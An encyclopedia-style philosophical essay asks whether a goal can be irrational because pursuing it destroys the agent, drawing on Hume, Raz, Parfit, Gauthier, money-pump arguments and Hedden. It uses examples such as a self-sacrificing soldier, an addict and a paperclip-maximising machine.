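# Can a goal be irrational because pursuing it destroys the pursuer?

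## What it would mean for a goal to be irrational

A self-destroying goal is one whose pursuit or achievement destroys the agent that has it. Whether such a goal can be irrational for that reason alone is a question about practical rationality, which concerns how agents ought to decide and act. One long tradition holds that reasoning can show an agent how to get what it wants but cannot show that it wants the wrong thing. On that view, a fatal goal is no more irrational than a harmless one. Other philosophers hold that a rational agent wants what is worth wanting, or that anyone who values anything must already value staying in existence. The disagreement also matters for artificial intelligence, where the first view is closely related to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

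Goals that destroy their pursuer can be very different. A soldier throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible uses up all the other metal and then turns its own body into paperclips. A man craves a drug so badly that he loses his health and his job to it, and with them his ability to keep taking it. People tend to admire the soldier, pity the addict, and find the machine absurd, but these reactions don't settle whether any of the three is irrational.

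### Final goals and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way uses the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for that person to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing. Avoiding smokers is an instrumental goal here, and it loses its point if the person stops wanting to quit.

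The soldier's final goal is that the others live, and covering the grenade is his means. He expects to die, but his death is neither his goal nor his means, and he would be delighted if the grenade turned out to be a dud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a milder example, in which a dentist intends to pull a tooth and knows that it will hurt, but need not intend the pain. The machine does intend its own dismantling, because that is how it gets the last few paperclips. It stays intact until it calculates that dismantling itself would yield more paperclips. The addict's ruin serves nothing that he wants. An agent could also have its own destruction as its final goal.

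An agent's goal can be achieved after the agent has ceased to exist. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, describes a writer who spends her last months, in agony, finishing a book that she wants people to read after her death. If someone throws the typescript away the minute she dies, Fehige argues, that person has harmed her, because she wanted people to read the book and would not have settled for just believing that they would. Even someone who doubts that the dead can be harmed can accept this claim about what she wanted. The claim is enough to refute the argument against self-destroying goals that nobody can get what they want by ceasing to exist. The soldier and the machine get what they wanted, but the addict does not if he wanted to go on taking the drug.

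### Two meanings of "irrational"

An agent is structurally irrational when its own beliefs, preferences and intentions do not cohere. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that this requires getting on the bike now, and does not intend to get on the bike. An agent is substantively irrational when it wants or does something that it has no good reason to want or do, whatever attitudes it started with. Their example is betting one's life savings on a horse race. The gambler's attitudes may cohere perfectly, but there are strong reasons against the bet.

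An observer can detect structural irrationality without knowing the agent's circumstances or having any opinion about what is worth having. Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but both can see that he cannot sensibly hold the two together. The same holds for goals. If the goal were murder instead of buying groceries, the incoherence would be the same. A charge of structural irrationality against self-destroying goals would therefore be powerful, because it would need no agreement about value. But it is also hard to make, because structural irrationality typically lies in a combination of attitudes, and the goal is only one of them.

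Kiesewetter and Worsnip also describe Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. If she does not intend to do it, her belief conflicts with her intentions. On what philosophers call the "narrow-scope" reading of the rule she breaks, her belief commits her to forming the intention. On the "wide-scope" reading, she only has to end the conflict, which she can do by giving up the belief. Neither reading implies that the aim itself is irrational.

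Incoherence generally takes at least two attitudes, but there may be exceptions. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that the philosopher John Broome suggests that believing a contradiction, "p and not-p", is structurally irrational by itself. Someone who thinks self-destroying goals are irrational in themselves could argue in the same way, but would have to find something like a contradiction inside the goal. There seems to be none in "the others live and I die", which describes a possible state of affairs.

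Broome is also among those who reserve the word "rationality" for the structural kind. One argument for doing so concerns Lois, whose fish contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she doesn't know about the salmonella, so she is not irrational if she eats it. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that only the reasons available to an agent count. Either way, a man who lay down on a live grenade believing it was a tin can would be unlucky rather than irrational, so the interesting cases of self-destruction are those in which the agent knows that pursuing its goal will destroy it.

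### Hume on choosing one's own ruin

The classic argument for exempting final goals from rational criticism comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that reasoning only traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects. Neither motivates anyone by itself. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and if he did not care about the debt, the total would not matter to him. Learning that one thing causes another matters only to someone who already cares about one of the two. Hume adds that only an impulse can hold back another impulse. Since reasoning supplies no impulse of its own, it can neither produce nor oppose a passion (his word for desires and emotions generally). He concludes, in his best-known line,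 that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

Hume takes "contrary to reason" to mean in conflict with the truth. A belief can conflict with the truth because it is a kind of copy of the world, and it is false if the copy does not match. A man's anger no more represents something than his thirst or his height does. Hume concludes that a passion cannot be contrary to reason, since it is not a copy of anything.

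Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two loose senses. It may rest on a false belief that something exists, as when someone hears a stair creak and fears a burglar who isn't there. Or the person may be wrong about causes and effects and choose means that will not achieve the end. The soldier would be open to the first criticism if the grenade were a toy, and the machine to the second if its body were made of something that cannot become a paperclip. But strictly speaking, Hume says, the judgment is unreasonable and never the passion. Once the mistake is corrected, the desire goes away without a struggle, as a longing for a fruit stops when one learns that it does not taste good.

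Where there is no such mistake, Hume thinks there is nothing to criticise. In his most quoted example, someone would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on one finger, and Hume denies that this preference conflicts with reason. His next sentence is more relevant to self-destroying goals. "'Tis not contrary to reason for me to chuse my total ruin," he writes, even to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness. Hume's point is that the size of a loss, even the loss of everything the agent has, does not make a preference false. "Ruin" need not mean death, but the argument would be the same if it did. The passage does not recommend self-sacrifice or warn against it, since one of the preferences is extremely selfish and the other extremely generous.

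Hume offers an explanation for why throwing one's life away seems so plainly irrational. Some desires, he says, are so calm that people know them mainly by their effects and mistake them for reason. His examples include "the love of life", benevolence and kindness to children. If he is right, the sense that self-destruction is contrary to reason is itself a desire that most people have and the paperclip machine may lack. There could still be a rational requirement to stay alive, but a strong feeling that there is one would be rather weak evidence for it, because people would have that feeling either way.

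### Humean instrumentalism

Philosophers have drawn from these passages a view called Humean instrumentalism, on which reason can criticise means and combinations of attitudes, but no final goal taken by itself. Hume may not have held this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many commentators read him as a sceptic about practical reason, for whom even failing to take the means to one's ends is not irrational. The entry illustrates the problem with that position using an example from Broome. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the only escape is through the open window, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. He has no false beliefs, so on this reading of Hume there is nothing to criticise, though the man seems clearly irrational.

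An instrumentalist can explain the man's irrationality by pointing out that he intends to live but does not intend to do the one thing he knows is necessary to survive. But this explanation depends on his wanting to live. A man who sat on the same windowsill with no wish to survive would not be irrational in this way.

Instrumentalists can therefore criticise some self-destruction that Hume would let pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if reasons depend on desires, choosing one's total ruin is unreasonable whenever it conflicts with one's strongest present desires, even if no false belief is involved. Fehige, who defends a moderate instrumentalism, discusses people with a final desire to drink paint. Such people may well also have a strong desire to survive, and they should consider both desires when deciding. Fehige thinks they should drink the paint if they really wanted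 to and no other desire were at stake. He also thinks a person can have good reason to get rid of a desire for cigarettes, because more of that person's desires would be satisfied without it.

The most natural criticism of the addict is that he is giving up a great deal of what he wants for a little of it. He wants his health and his job as well as the drug, and he wants to be able to take the drug next year. But this criticism depends on his other wants, so it would not apply to an addict who cared about nothing beyond tonight. Critics of instrumentalism tend to regard that as a reason to reject the theory.

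It is less clear what Fehige could say about the machine. He understands wanting something as being disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of it, and he dismisses the desires of robots and thermostats as a parody of the real thing. On his account, a machine without feelings would have no ends. The paperclip example needs only a thinner notion, on which a goal is whatever an agent's choices steer towards. Fehige objects to thin notions because a mere tendency to do something gives nobody a reason to do it. That is a fair objection to calling the machine wise, but it doesn't support calling it irrational.

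The main rivals of instrumentalism hold that reasons come from what is valuable independently of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button coheres with everything else about him. He ought to have that intention if reasons come from desires, but presumably not if they come from independent value. A believer in independent value can condemn the paperclip machine on the same grounds, but the fault would then be that paperclips are worth so little, which would be true even if the machine survived. On the same theory, the soldier may be entirely rational.

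### Raz's challenge

Humean instrumentalism depends on separating reasoning about means, which can go wrong, from having final goals, which cannot. Joseph Raz thought this separation was a mistake. *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (Raz 2005) starts from the claim that having an end does not by itself give anyone a reason to pursue it. Deciding to kill someone does not give a would-be murderer a reason to use poison. A mother who cares only about her career still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old, even though feeding the child is not one of her ends. For Raz, the reasons for taking a means come from the value of what it leads to.

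This leaves the question of what is wrong with people who fail to pursue their own ends. Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows that she cannot buy it without making an offer, and says she never intends to make one. He argues that she is not functioning properly as an agent, whether or not the car is worth buying, and that the faults behind such failures also affect the choice of ends. A teacher shows weakness of will if he believes he ought to care about teaching well but does not, and also if he cares but never writes the comments on essays that he considers essential. Chronic dithering can keep people from adopting an end or from carrying one out. Since the same standards apply to choosing ends and pursuing them, Raz concludes that there is no distinct instrumental rationality.

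Raz's conclusion is contested. Incoherent people feel some pressure to change their attitudes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a standard of good functioning, like the standard for good eyesight, can explain that pressure. There also seems to be at least one skill specific to reasoning about means, which is weighing how much one wants an end against how likely a given step is to bring it about. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of broader worries about whether anyone has reason to be coherent. If those worries are sound, they also weaken any argument that a self-destroying goal is irrational because it is incoherent with something else, since that incoherence alone would not show that the agent has a reason to change.

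Raz challenges the instrumentalist's view that means are open to rational criticism in a way that ends are not. If he is right, an agent can adopt an end badly by failing to respond to reasons that it was in a position to recognise. But he gives no argument that the agent's own destruction is always a decisive reason against an end. The soldier may have correctly judged that the other lives mattered more than his own.

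### The exact question

Suppose an agent wants some goal, G, for its own sake and knows that pursuing or achieving G will end the agent's existence. Are these facts ever enough to make G irrational, without further premises about what else the agent wants or what is valuable? With such premises, the question is often easy to answer. The addict's craving deprives him of other things he wants, and the madman's war is a terrible thing to want. Without those premises, it is much harder to show that G is irrational. If the bare facts were enough, they would be enough in every case, including the soldier's, so a single fully rational agent with a self-destroying goal would show that they are not.

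A goal might be irrational for any of four reasons. It might be self-defeating, so that pursuing it means it is achieved less well. Pursuing it might violate some requirement of consistency over time. The goal might not be worth having. Or an agent might have to value its own existence to value anything at all.

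## Self-defeating, self-effacing and self-destroying aims

People often call a fatal goal self-defeating, but destroying oneself is different from defeating one's aims, and either can happen without the other. Self-defeat would be a serious charge, because an agent that gets less of what it wants by pursuing it seems to be going wrong by its own standards. A critic would then not have to show that the goal is worthless. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, drew the distinctions needed to tell these cases apart.

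### Direct and indirect self-defeat

Parfit defines self-defeat for theories about how people ought to act, each of which gives people certain aims. His main example is the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person the aim that his own life go as well as possible for him. The definitions also apply to a single goal if we treat it as a theory with only that aim.

A theory is indirectly self-defeating for an individual if he achieves its aims less well by trying to achieve them. Parfit sets aside cases in which the fault lies with the person rather than the theory, such as a man who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it but keeps misjudging the risk and going to prison. Parfit is interested in cases in which someone never does anything that is worse for him than the alternatives, yet would have been better off with a different character.

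One of these cases is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. Suppose that happiness is what makes a life go well. Kate works so hard that she often collapses from exhaustion and is then depressed for a while. She would be happier if she worked a little less and let her books be slightly worse. But to always stop in time, she would have to care much less about her books, and then she would find writing boring, which would make her even less happy than overworking does. So Kate would be less happy if she never acted against her own happiness.

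Another case does not depend on equating a good life with a happy one. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he promises a passing driver a large reward for taking him home. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Both therefore know that the man will not pay once he is home, so the driver refuses and the man spends the night in the desert. He would have been better off if he were someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

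In both stories the damage comes from the person's motives, whereas in direct self-defeat it comes from the acts themselves. A theory is directly self-defeating for an individual if successfully following it is certain to make him achieve its aims less well than if he had not. It is directly collectively self-defeating if, when all the members of a group successfully follow it, each member's aims are certain to be achieved less well than if none of them had. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police question two people separately about a joint crime. If both confess, each gets ten years, and if both stay silent, each gets two. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets twelve years. Confessing saves each prisoner two years whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves ten years instead of the two they would serve if both stayed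 silent.

The Self-interest Theory can be directly self-defeating only collectively. Parfit argues that it cannot be directly self-defeating for one person, because following it successfully means doing whatever is best for one's life, and doing that cannot be certain to make one's life worse. The same argument applies to any aim that a single agent keeps throughout, provided that the agent ranks the possible outcomes consistently. So if a lone agent's self-destroying goal is self-defeating at all, it will usually be indirectly rather than directly so.

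A theory is self-effacing if, by its own standards, its followers ought to stop believing it. Parfit imagines that lie detectors become so cheap and accurate that nobody can deceive anyone. Believers in the Self-interest Theory might then do better if they came to believe it rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them, since other people would trust them. They might have to pay hypnotists to give them this belief and make them forget the visit, because it is hard to keep a belief one remembers paying for. If everyone would do better by giving up the Self-interest Theory, it would be self-effacing. But it would not be self-defeating, since people who gave it up for this reason would be better off, which is the theory's aim.

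### Why indirect self-defeat need not be a fault

Parfit holds that an indirectly self-defeating theory does not fail in its own terms. In his example, Kate would have a worse life if she never acted against her own interests, so the Self-interest Theory implies that she should keep her obsessive love of her books. If she rid herself of it and became bored, that would be no objection to the theory, because she would have gone against it. Parfit compares this to a patient who dies after refusing his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate, a death for which nobody could blame the doctor.

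On this defence, the Self-interest Theory has the odd implication that it is rational for Kate to keep a motive that makes her act irrationally. When she works herself to exhaustion, she acts irrationally by the theory's standards, because she knows that it is worse for her. Parfit thinks that any plausible theory must allow for this, and argues for it with a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so that they cannot identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He reels about the room, saying that he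 loves his children and so the robber should kill them. Threats and torture are useless against someone in this state, and the robber can only flee. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", because it was rational to take the drug even though the man's behaviour afterwards is crazy.

Some people may be unable to change motives that are bad for them. Parfit asks whether this would count against the theory that gave them those motives, and answers with another imaginary case. In it, Satan knows which theory of rationality is true and makes sure that anyone who believes it does badly by its standards. People would then be better off not believing the theory, but it would still be true.

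Wiland (2008), in *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories*, objects that Parfit does not escape the problem by turning from choosing acts to choosing dispositions. Whatever stops people from achieving a theory's aims by trying to do what it recommends can also stop them from acquiring the dispositions it recommends by trying to acquire them. He argues that the trouble comes from the nature of choosing itself and has little to do with what people choose. Wiland (2010), in *The Limits of Maximization*, raises a similar objection to consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are. They sometimes recommend adopting another way of making decisions because it would have better results, and the objection applies to that recommendation. For example, trying to fall asleep keeps insomniacs awake, and so does trying not to mind being awake if they do it in order to fall asleep.

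The objection is strongest against people who still have to acquire the helpful motive. Kate already has hers and only needs to keep it, and the drug in the robbery case works however much the man calculates before he takes it. Sometimes there may be no indirect way to achieve the theory's aims, and then they may be out of reach. That might be a problem for a moral theory that is supposed to guide people. It is a much weaker objection to a goal, since wanting to sleep is not irrational just because trying to sleep keeps one awake.

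### When a useful disposition turns fatal

An agent can have excellent reasons to acquire a disposition that later kills it. The philosopher David Gauthier held that if it is in someone's interests to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, explains that Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises even when breaking them would be better for us. People who are ready to break their promises cannot always hide it, and others will shut them out of profitable agreements, so it is better to be trustworthy. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to act as a trustworthy person does, even when doing so is against one's interests.

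Parfit applies the same reasoning to threats. Two people who cannot deceive each other share a desert island. One has a bomb and is disposed to carry out any threat he makes, even if he will die too, and he uses threats to make the other man his slave. The slave can free himself only by becoming disposed to ignore all threats, because there is no point in threatening someone who will certainly ignore it. He succeeds, but the man with the bomb then carelessly threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's original view implied that it would be rational for the slave to refuse and die, because he had good reason to acquire his disposition. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion.

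Gauthier later added the condition that acting on a disposition is rational only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. This seems to let the man hand over the coconut, since his disposition is about to kill him. But Parfit adds that the disposition once saved the man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. On the whole, the man did well to acquire it. So the revised view still implies that he should keep the coconut and be blown to pieces, even though he could soon have been free.

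Gauthier could weaken his view further and hold that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is in one's interests. This gives the right answer about the coconut, but it undermines the argument about promises, because someone who could break a promise quickly and secretly would be better off losing his trustworthiness for just long enough to do so. In the robbery case, suppose that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the man does not need to act crazily to convince him. The man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Being insane is in his interests at that moment, so even this version of Gauthier's view implies that burning them is rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

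Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they accepted his view. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true. Gauthier had conceded as much when he imagined a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality. Gauthier also used nuclear deterrence to argue that anyone who accepts a policy of retaliating if attacked cannot consistently call the retaliation irrational. But the enemy is deterred by the intention to retaliate, and if the policy works, nobody retaliates. In Parfit's other cases the agent does have to expect the harmful acts, but they are unwelcome side effects of a useful state of mind and don't make it any more useful.

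Parfit has the stronger argument here. A good reason to make oneself willing to die is not always a good reason to die when the time comes. But the island story shows that the refusal is irrational only for someone who cares more about his life than about a coconut. Parfit calls the refusal irrational because it is disastrous for the man and better for no one. Another man might have the final goal of never giving in to a threat, whatever the consequences. By refusing, he would get what he wanted, and a Humean instrumentalist could not use this story to show that wanting it was irrational.

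### Whether direct self-defeat is an objection

Parfit takes direct self-defeat more seriously, at least in morality. He thinks the Self-interest Theory survives the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is about what each individual should do, and each prisoner does what is best for himself. A morality, by contrast, is supposed to work when everyone follows it. Ordinary morality requires parents to give priority to their own children. Parfit describes two parents who cannot communicate, each of whom can save either his own child from a lesser harm or the other's child from a greater one. If both save their own, both children suffer the greater harm. He concludes that ordinary morality needs revising.

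Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues that direct self-defeat, by itself, is no reason to reject a general theory of what people ought to do, all things considered. One objection to directly self-defeating theories is that they are inconsistent, because in a prisoner's dilemma each prisoner seemingly ought to confess, yet they ought not both to confess. Fullhart replies that these verdicts don't contradict each other, because they compare different options. From what he calls the Act Perspective, each prisoner chooses between confessing and staying silent, and treats the other's choice as part of the circumstances. From the Pattern Perspective, the options are whole combinations of choices, and it is better for both to stay silent than for both to confess.

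But a prisoner can follow only one of them, so a critic may still object that the theory gives no usable guidance. Fullhart answers that only the Act Perspective should guide action, because it includes information that the Pattern Perspective leaves out. He imagines 100,000 people living under a dictatorship that controls them with electric bracelets. The bracelets fail for a few minutes, which leaves no time to communicate. If everyone removed theirs and revolted, they could overthrow the government, but anyone who removes a bracelet while others keep theirs on faces years of torture and then execution. The best pattern would be for everyone to revolt, but each person can be confident that somebody will lose their nerve, so each should keep the bracelet on.

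This way of thinking may seem to let people off too easily. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in the literature, is the best person to comment on a student's job talk, and he could easily do it in time, but he knows he won't. Fullhart thinks the professor should turn the student down so she can ask someone more punctual, though she can still blame him for being unwilling to do something so easy. Fullhart concedes that some fields, such as morality, may have further requirements that a self-defeating theory cannot meet. He leaves indirect self-defeat aside, partly because it can arise simply from people's limited information.

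His argument is convincing where somebody else controls part of the pattern. A prisoner can stay silent, but he cannot choose that both prisoners stay silent. The argument is less convincing when one agent makes all the choices. Fullhart discusses a man attached to a machine that runs an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can go up one setting and receive $10,000. The extra pain is so slight that he always prefers to go up, so if he considers only each week's choice, he ends up at 1,000. There he is in such agony that he would give up all the money to be back at 0. Fullhart replies that looking at the whole pattern would not help him, because wherever he planned to stop, he would prefer to stop one setting later.

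Even so, some stopping places are worse than others. The man would presumably rather be at setting 10 with $100,000 than at 0 with nothing, and he would certainly rather be at 0 than at 1,000. A theory seems to be a bad guide for him if it leads him to the one setting he would give up all his money to leave. Fullhart could blame the man's preferences, which are circular. If the last setting killed him, he would have destroyed himself step by step, preferring each step to stopping. But circular preferences would be just as much of a problem if the last setting only hurt, so they are no argument against self-destroying goals in particular.

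Even if direct self-defeat counts against a theory, it less clearly counts against a goal. A theory of rationality is supposed to guide people, so bad guidance is a defect in it. A goal is only something an agent wants. If pursuing it in a certain way gets the agent less of it, the goal itself gives the agent a reason to pursue it differently or to stop trying.

### Five kinds of self-destroying goal

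Parfit's definitions compare how well an agent achieves its aims with how well it would otherwise have achieved them, so whether the agent survives makes no difference in itself. Self-destroying goals fall into at least five kinds, and most are self-defeating only under particular conditions.

An agent can achieve some goals by destroying itself. The paperclip machine brings about more paperclips by dismantling itself than by staying intact. An agent whose final goal is its own destruction gets what it wants when it is destroyed. The soldier on the grenade is a similar case, though his death is only a side effect of saving the others. None of these goals is directly or indirectly self-defeating, since the agent achieves it in full, so if they are irrational, it must be for some other reason.

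Other goals are only partly achieved because the agent dies. A firefighter wants to rescue ten people from a burning building and is killed after bringing out four. He has not defeated his goal, because all ten would have died if he had stayed outside. Suppose he could have saved seven by stopping to put on breathing equipment. Then three more people died because of his haste, but that may have been a simple misjudgment, like the thief's. It would be one of Parfit's interesting cases of indirect self-defeat only if the fault lay in his motive. Perhaps nobody who wanted so desperately to save people could make himself stop for the equipment. Even then, his goal would give him a reason to train himself to stay calm.

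Pursuing a third kind of goal erodes the means of achieving it, as happens with the addict. Whether this defeats his goal depends on what he wants. He may want to spend as many nights as possible on the drug over his life. Taking all he can get every night would leave him fewer such nights, so he would achieve his goal better through moderation. If his craving is too strong for moderation, he will get fewer nights on the drug than he could have, and his goal is indirectly self-defeating.

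Alternatively, the addict may want only tonight's dose, and tomorrow want only tomorrow's. His aims then change from day to day, so Parfit's argument that one person cannot directly defeat his own aims no longer applies. Parfit uses his own untidiness as an example when discussing the theory that it is rational to do whatever best achieves one's present aims. At any moment he does best by not wasting energy on tidying up, but because he never tidies up, he achieves less at every moment. Fullhart uses the example of a Russian nobleman whose political donations at sixty cancel out those he made at twenty. The addict's case differs slightly, because on the first night he loses nothing by taking as much as he can. Parfit does not think that such cases refute the theory, because it concerns only what to do at each time, and at each time the person does what best achieves the aims he has then.

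Goals that include the agent's own survival are the easiest to defeat by dying. An alchemist who wants to live for ever shortens his life by drinking an elixir of mercury. If he did not know that the elixir was poisonous, he made a mistake about means. If he knew, he acted against his own goal, which gave him a strong reason not to drink it. Wanting to live for ever is not irrational merely because one way of trying is fatal.

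It is not always obvious whether a goal includes the agent's survival. Parfit distinguishes wanting one's child to be safe from wanting to save the child oneself, and he thinks a parent would be wrong to insist on saving the child if someone else had a better chance. A machine whose goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible can achieve it by dismantling itself, unlike a machine whose goal is to go on making them. Some goals require the agent both to survive and not to survive. For example, someone might want to be dead, with nothing of him left, and also to hear the speeches at his funeral. This goal is irrational because it contains a contradiction. A wish to be in two cities at once would be irrational for the same reason, though it would not be dangerous.

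Finally, pursuing a goal can end the agent's values while its body survives. A man might set out to rid himself of every desire, including the desire to be rid of them. If he succeeds, he has achieved his goal even though he no longer wants anything. The closest parallel is a self-effacing theory, whose aims may be better achieved once nobody believes it. Losing one's values can also defeat the goal. A campaigner who wants to end poverty may seek high office even though she knows power will make her stop caring about the poor. She defeats her goal if poverty ends up worse than if she had never sought office, but not if the laws she passes in her first year do more good than her later indifference does harm.

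Parfit points out a danger in such changes. Suppose everyone gave up consequentialism because the consequences would be better if they believed something else, and then forgot why they had done it. If their new morality later began to increase the risk of nuclear war, they would see no reason to revise it. He suggests that a few people should keep believing the old theory and preserve evidence of what happened, so they can warn the rest if things go wrong. An agent that changes its own values has no one to warn it unless it arranges this in advance, so it needs to be more confident that the change will serve its goal.

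## Whether consistency over time rules out self-destruction

Preferences that look harmless at any one moment can still lead an agent to ruin over a series of choices. Philosophers and economists use such series to argue that certain preferences are irrational, without assuming anything about what is worth wanting. If a critic could construct such a series for every agent with a self-destroying goal, the critic could show that all such agents go wrong by their own standards.

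### Money pumps

The best-known argument of this kind is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022) illustrates it in *Money-Pump Arguments* with a job negotiation in 1955. A dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. He could also offer her an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. She thinks one step up in rank is worth losing $500, so she prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But $1,000 matters more to her than two steps in rank, so she prefers assistant to full. She pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, another $20 to move to associate, and a third $20 to move back to full. She is back to her original offer with $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

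A candidate who knew the whole scheme in advance could work backwards from the last offer, see that going on meant paying for her original job, and stop at the assistant professorship. Gustafsson therefore describes a version that works even on people with foresight. In the dean's case, he makes up to three offers and stops as soon as she accepts one. The first is to keep the full professorship for $20, the second is the associate professorship, and the third is the assistant professorship. If she refuses all three, she keeps the full professorship for free. But she knows that she would accept the third offer, because she prefers assistant to full. She would therefore accept the second, because she prefers associate to assistant. Refusing the first offer thus means ending up as an associate professor, and she would rather pay $20 and be a full professor. She pays for something she could have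 had for free only because her preferences are circular.

The paperclip machine's preferences are not circular, because it always prefers more paperclips to fewer. It gives up its body, but it valued its body only as a means of making paperclips, so it has not needlessly lost anything it values. An exploiter also could not sell the machine its own dismantling and then sell its body back to it, because a dismantled machine cannot buy anything. If an agent with a self-destroying goal did have circular preferences, an exploiter would have to use a money pump before the agent was destroyed.

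### The Russian Nobleman

Preferences can also conflict because they change. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, adds exact sums to Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman. The nobleman is a fervent left-winger at twenty and knows that he will be an equally fervent right-winger by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. At twenty he can sign a binding contract that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. The law allows no larger donation. Fullhart ranks the four possible outcomes as the nobleman sees them at each age:

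| Rank | At 20 | At 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left-wing donation only | Right-wing donation only |
| 2 | No donation | No donation |
| 3 | Both donations | Both donations |
| 4 | Right-wing donation only | Left-wing donation only |

Whether or not his older self donates, the young man does better by signing. If the older man gives nothing, signing gets the young man his first choice instead of his second, and if the older man donates, it gets him his third instead of his fourth. The same reasoning leads the older man to donate. Together they spend the whole inheritance on donations that cancel out, although at both ages the nobleman would have preferred that neither donation be made.

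Hedden compares the nobleman's case to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the two prisoners are the same man at different ages. Nobody thinks that two prisoners who both confess must have irrational preferences, and Hedden thinks the nobleman need not have them either. He argues that rationality can require an agent to do only what she can do and believes she can do, and that its requirements depend on her present beliefs and desires. For example, if a hiker can wade across a swollen creek but doesn't know it, it would be bizarre to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. Hedden concludes that only decisions an agent can make at the time can be judged rational or irrational. These include a decision to carry out a series of actions over forty years, but not the series itself.

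Whether the nobleman was irrational depends on what he believed. If he thought at twenty that he could bind his older self, he should have decided to give early and not late, and it was irrational to leave himself free to make the second donation. If he thought he had no influence over his older self, signing the contract was the right decision. The later donation was also right, given what he wanted by then, so the money was wasted even though neither decision was irrational.

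Hedden suggests that circular preferences may be irrational because there cannot be more reason to want A than B, more reason to want B than C, and more reason to want C than A. If so, they would be irrational even if nobody ever exploited them. He also describes a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to someone one at a time. If she eats infinitely many, she goes to Hell, and if she eats only finitely many, she goes to Heaven. She wants above all to go to Heaven, and after that to eat as much apple as she can. No single slice can make the difference, so she eats every slice and goes to Hell. Hedden thinks there is probably nothing wrong with her preferences.

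In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends a similar view about beliefs. He imagines a machine that vaporises a woman in New York and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman, but what each duplicate ought to believe depends only on her evidence. Hedden infers that the requirements of rationality do not depend on who is the same person as whom. If that is also true of goals, whether an agent will still exist when its goal is achieved cannot in itself affect whether the goal is rational.

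Critics reply that reasoning and acting take time. A review of Hedden's later book, *Reasons without Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of getting a degree, which involves choosing a subject and then sticking with it through the required courses. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues against the book that rationality includes at least one requirement over time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. These objections are reasonable, but it is hard to see how they would help a critic of self-destroying goals, since a hunger striker who refuses food for two months also sticks to his plan and fills in its details.

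The nobleman's trouble comes from wanting different things at different ages. It could take a fatal form if at twenty he irrevocably arranged to die for the revolution at sixty, by which time he would rather live. But the conflict would be the same if the arrangement cost him only money. The paperclip machine wants the same thing throughout, so its earlier and later choices do not work against each other. (Whether a rational agent has to keep its goals over time is a separate question.)

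### Ahmed's test

Someone who rejects Hedden's view and thinks rationality does apply to series of choices needs a way to tell good series from bad ones. Arif Ahmed proposes one in *Rational choice*. He wants a definition on which any irrational person could in principle be argued out of their choices by their own standards, while a rational person could be argued out of theirs only with new information. This is a useful test for self-destroying goals, because a machine that does not care about its survival will not be persuaded by being told that it should.

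Ahmed represents an agent by a choice function, C. For any set of options, C picks out those the agent would be willing to take if it had to take exactly one. A decision tree, T, is a series of choices that branches until it reaches final outcomes. T∗ is the set of all the final outcomes in the tree, and C∗(T) is the set of outcomes the agent might reach by choosing as C allows at every point. The choice function is rational if and only if, for every tree,

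C∗(T) ⊆ C(T∗).

The agent's choices must lead only to outcomes it would have been willing to pick at the start, if it could have chosen directly from all the final outcomes.

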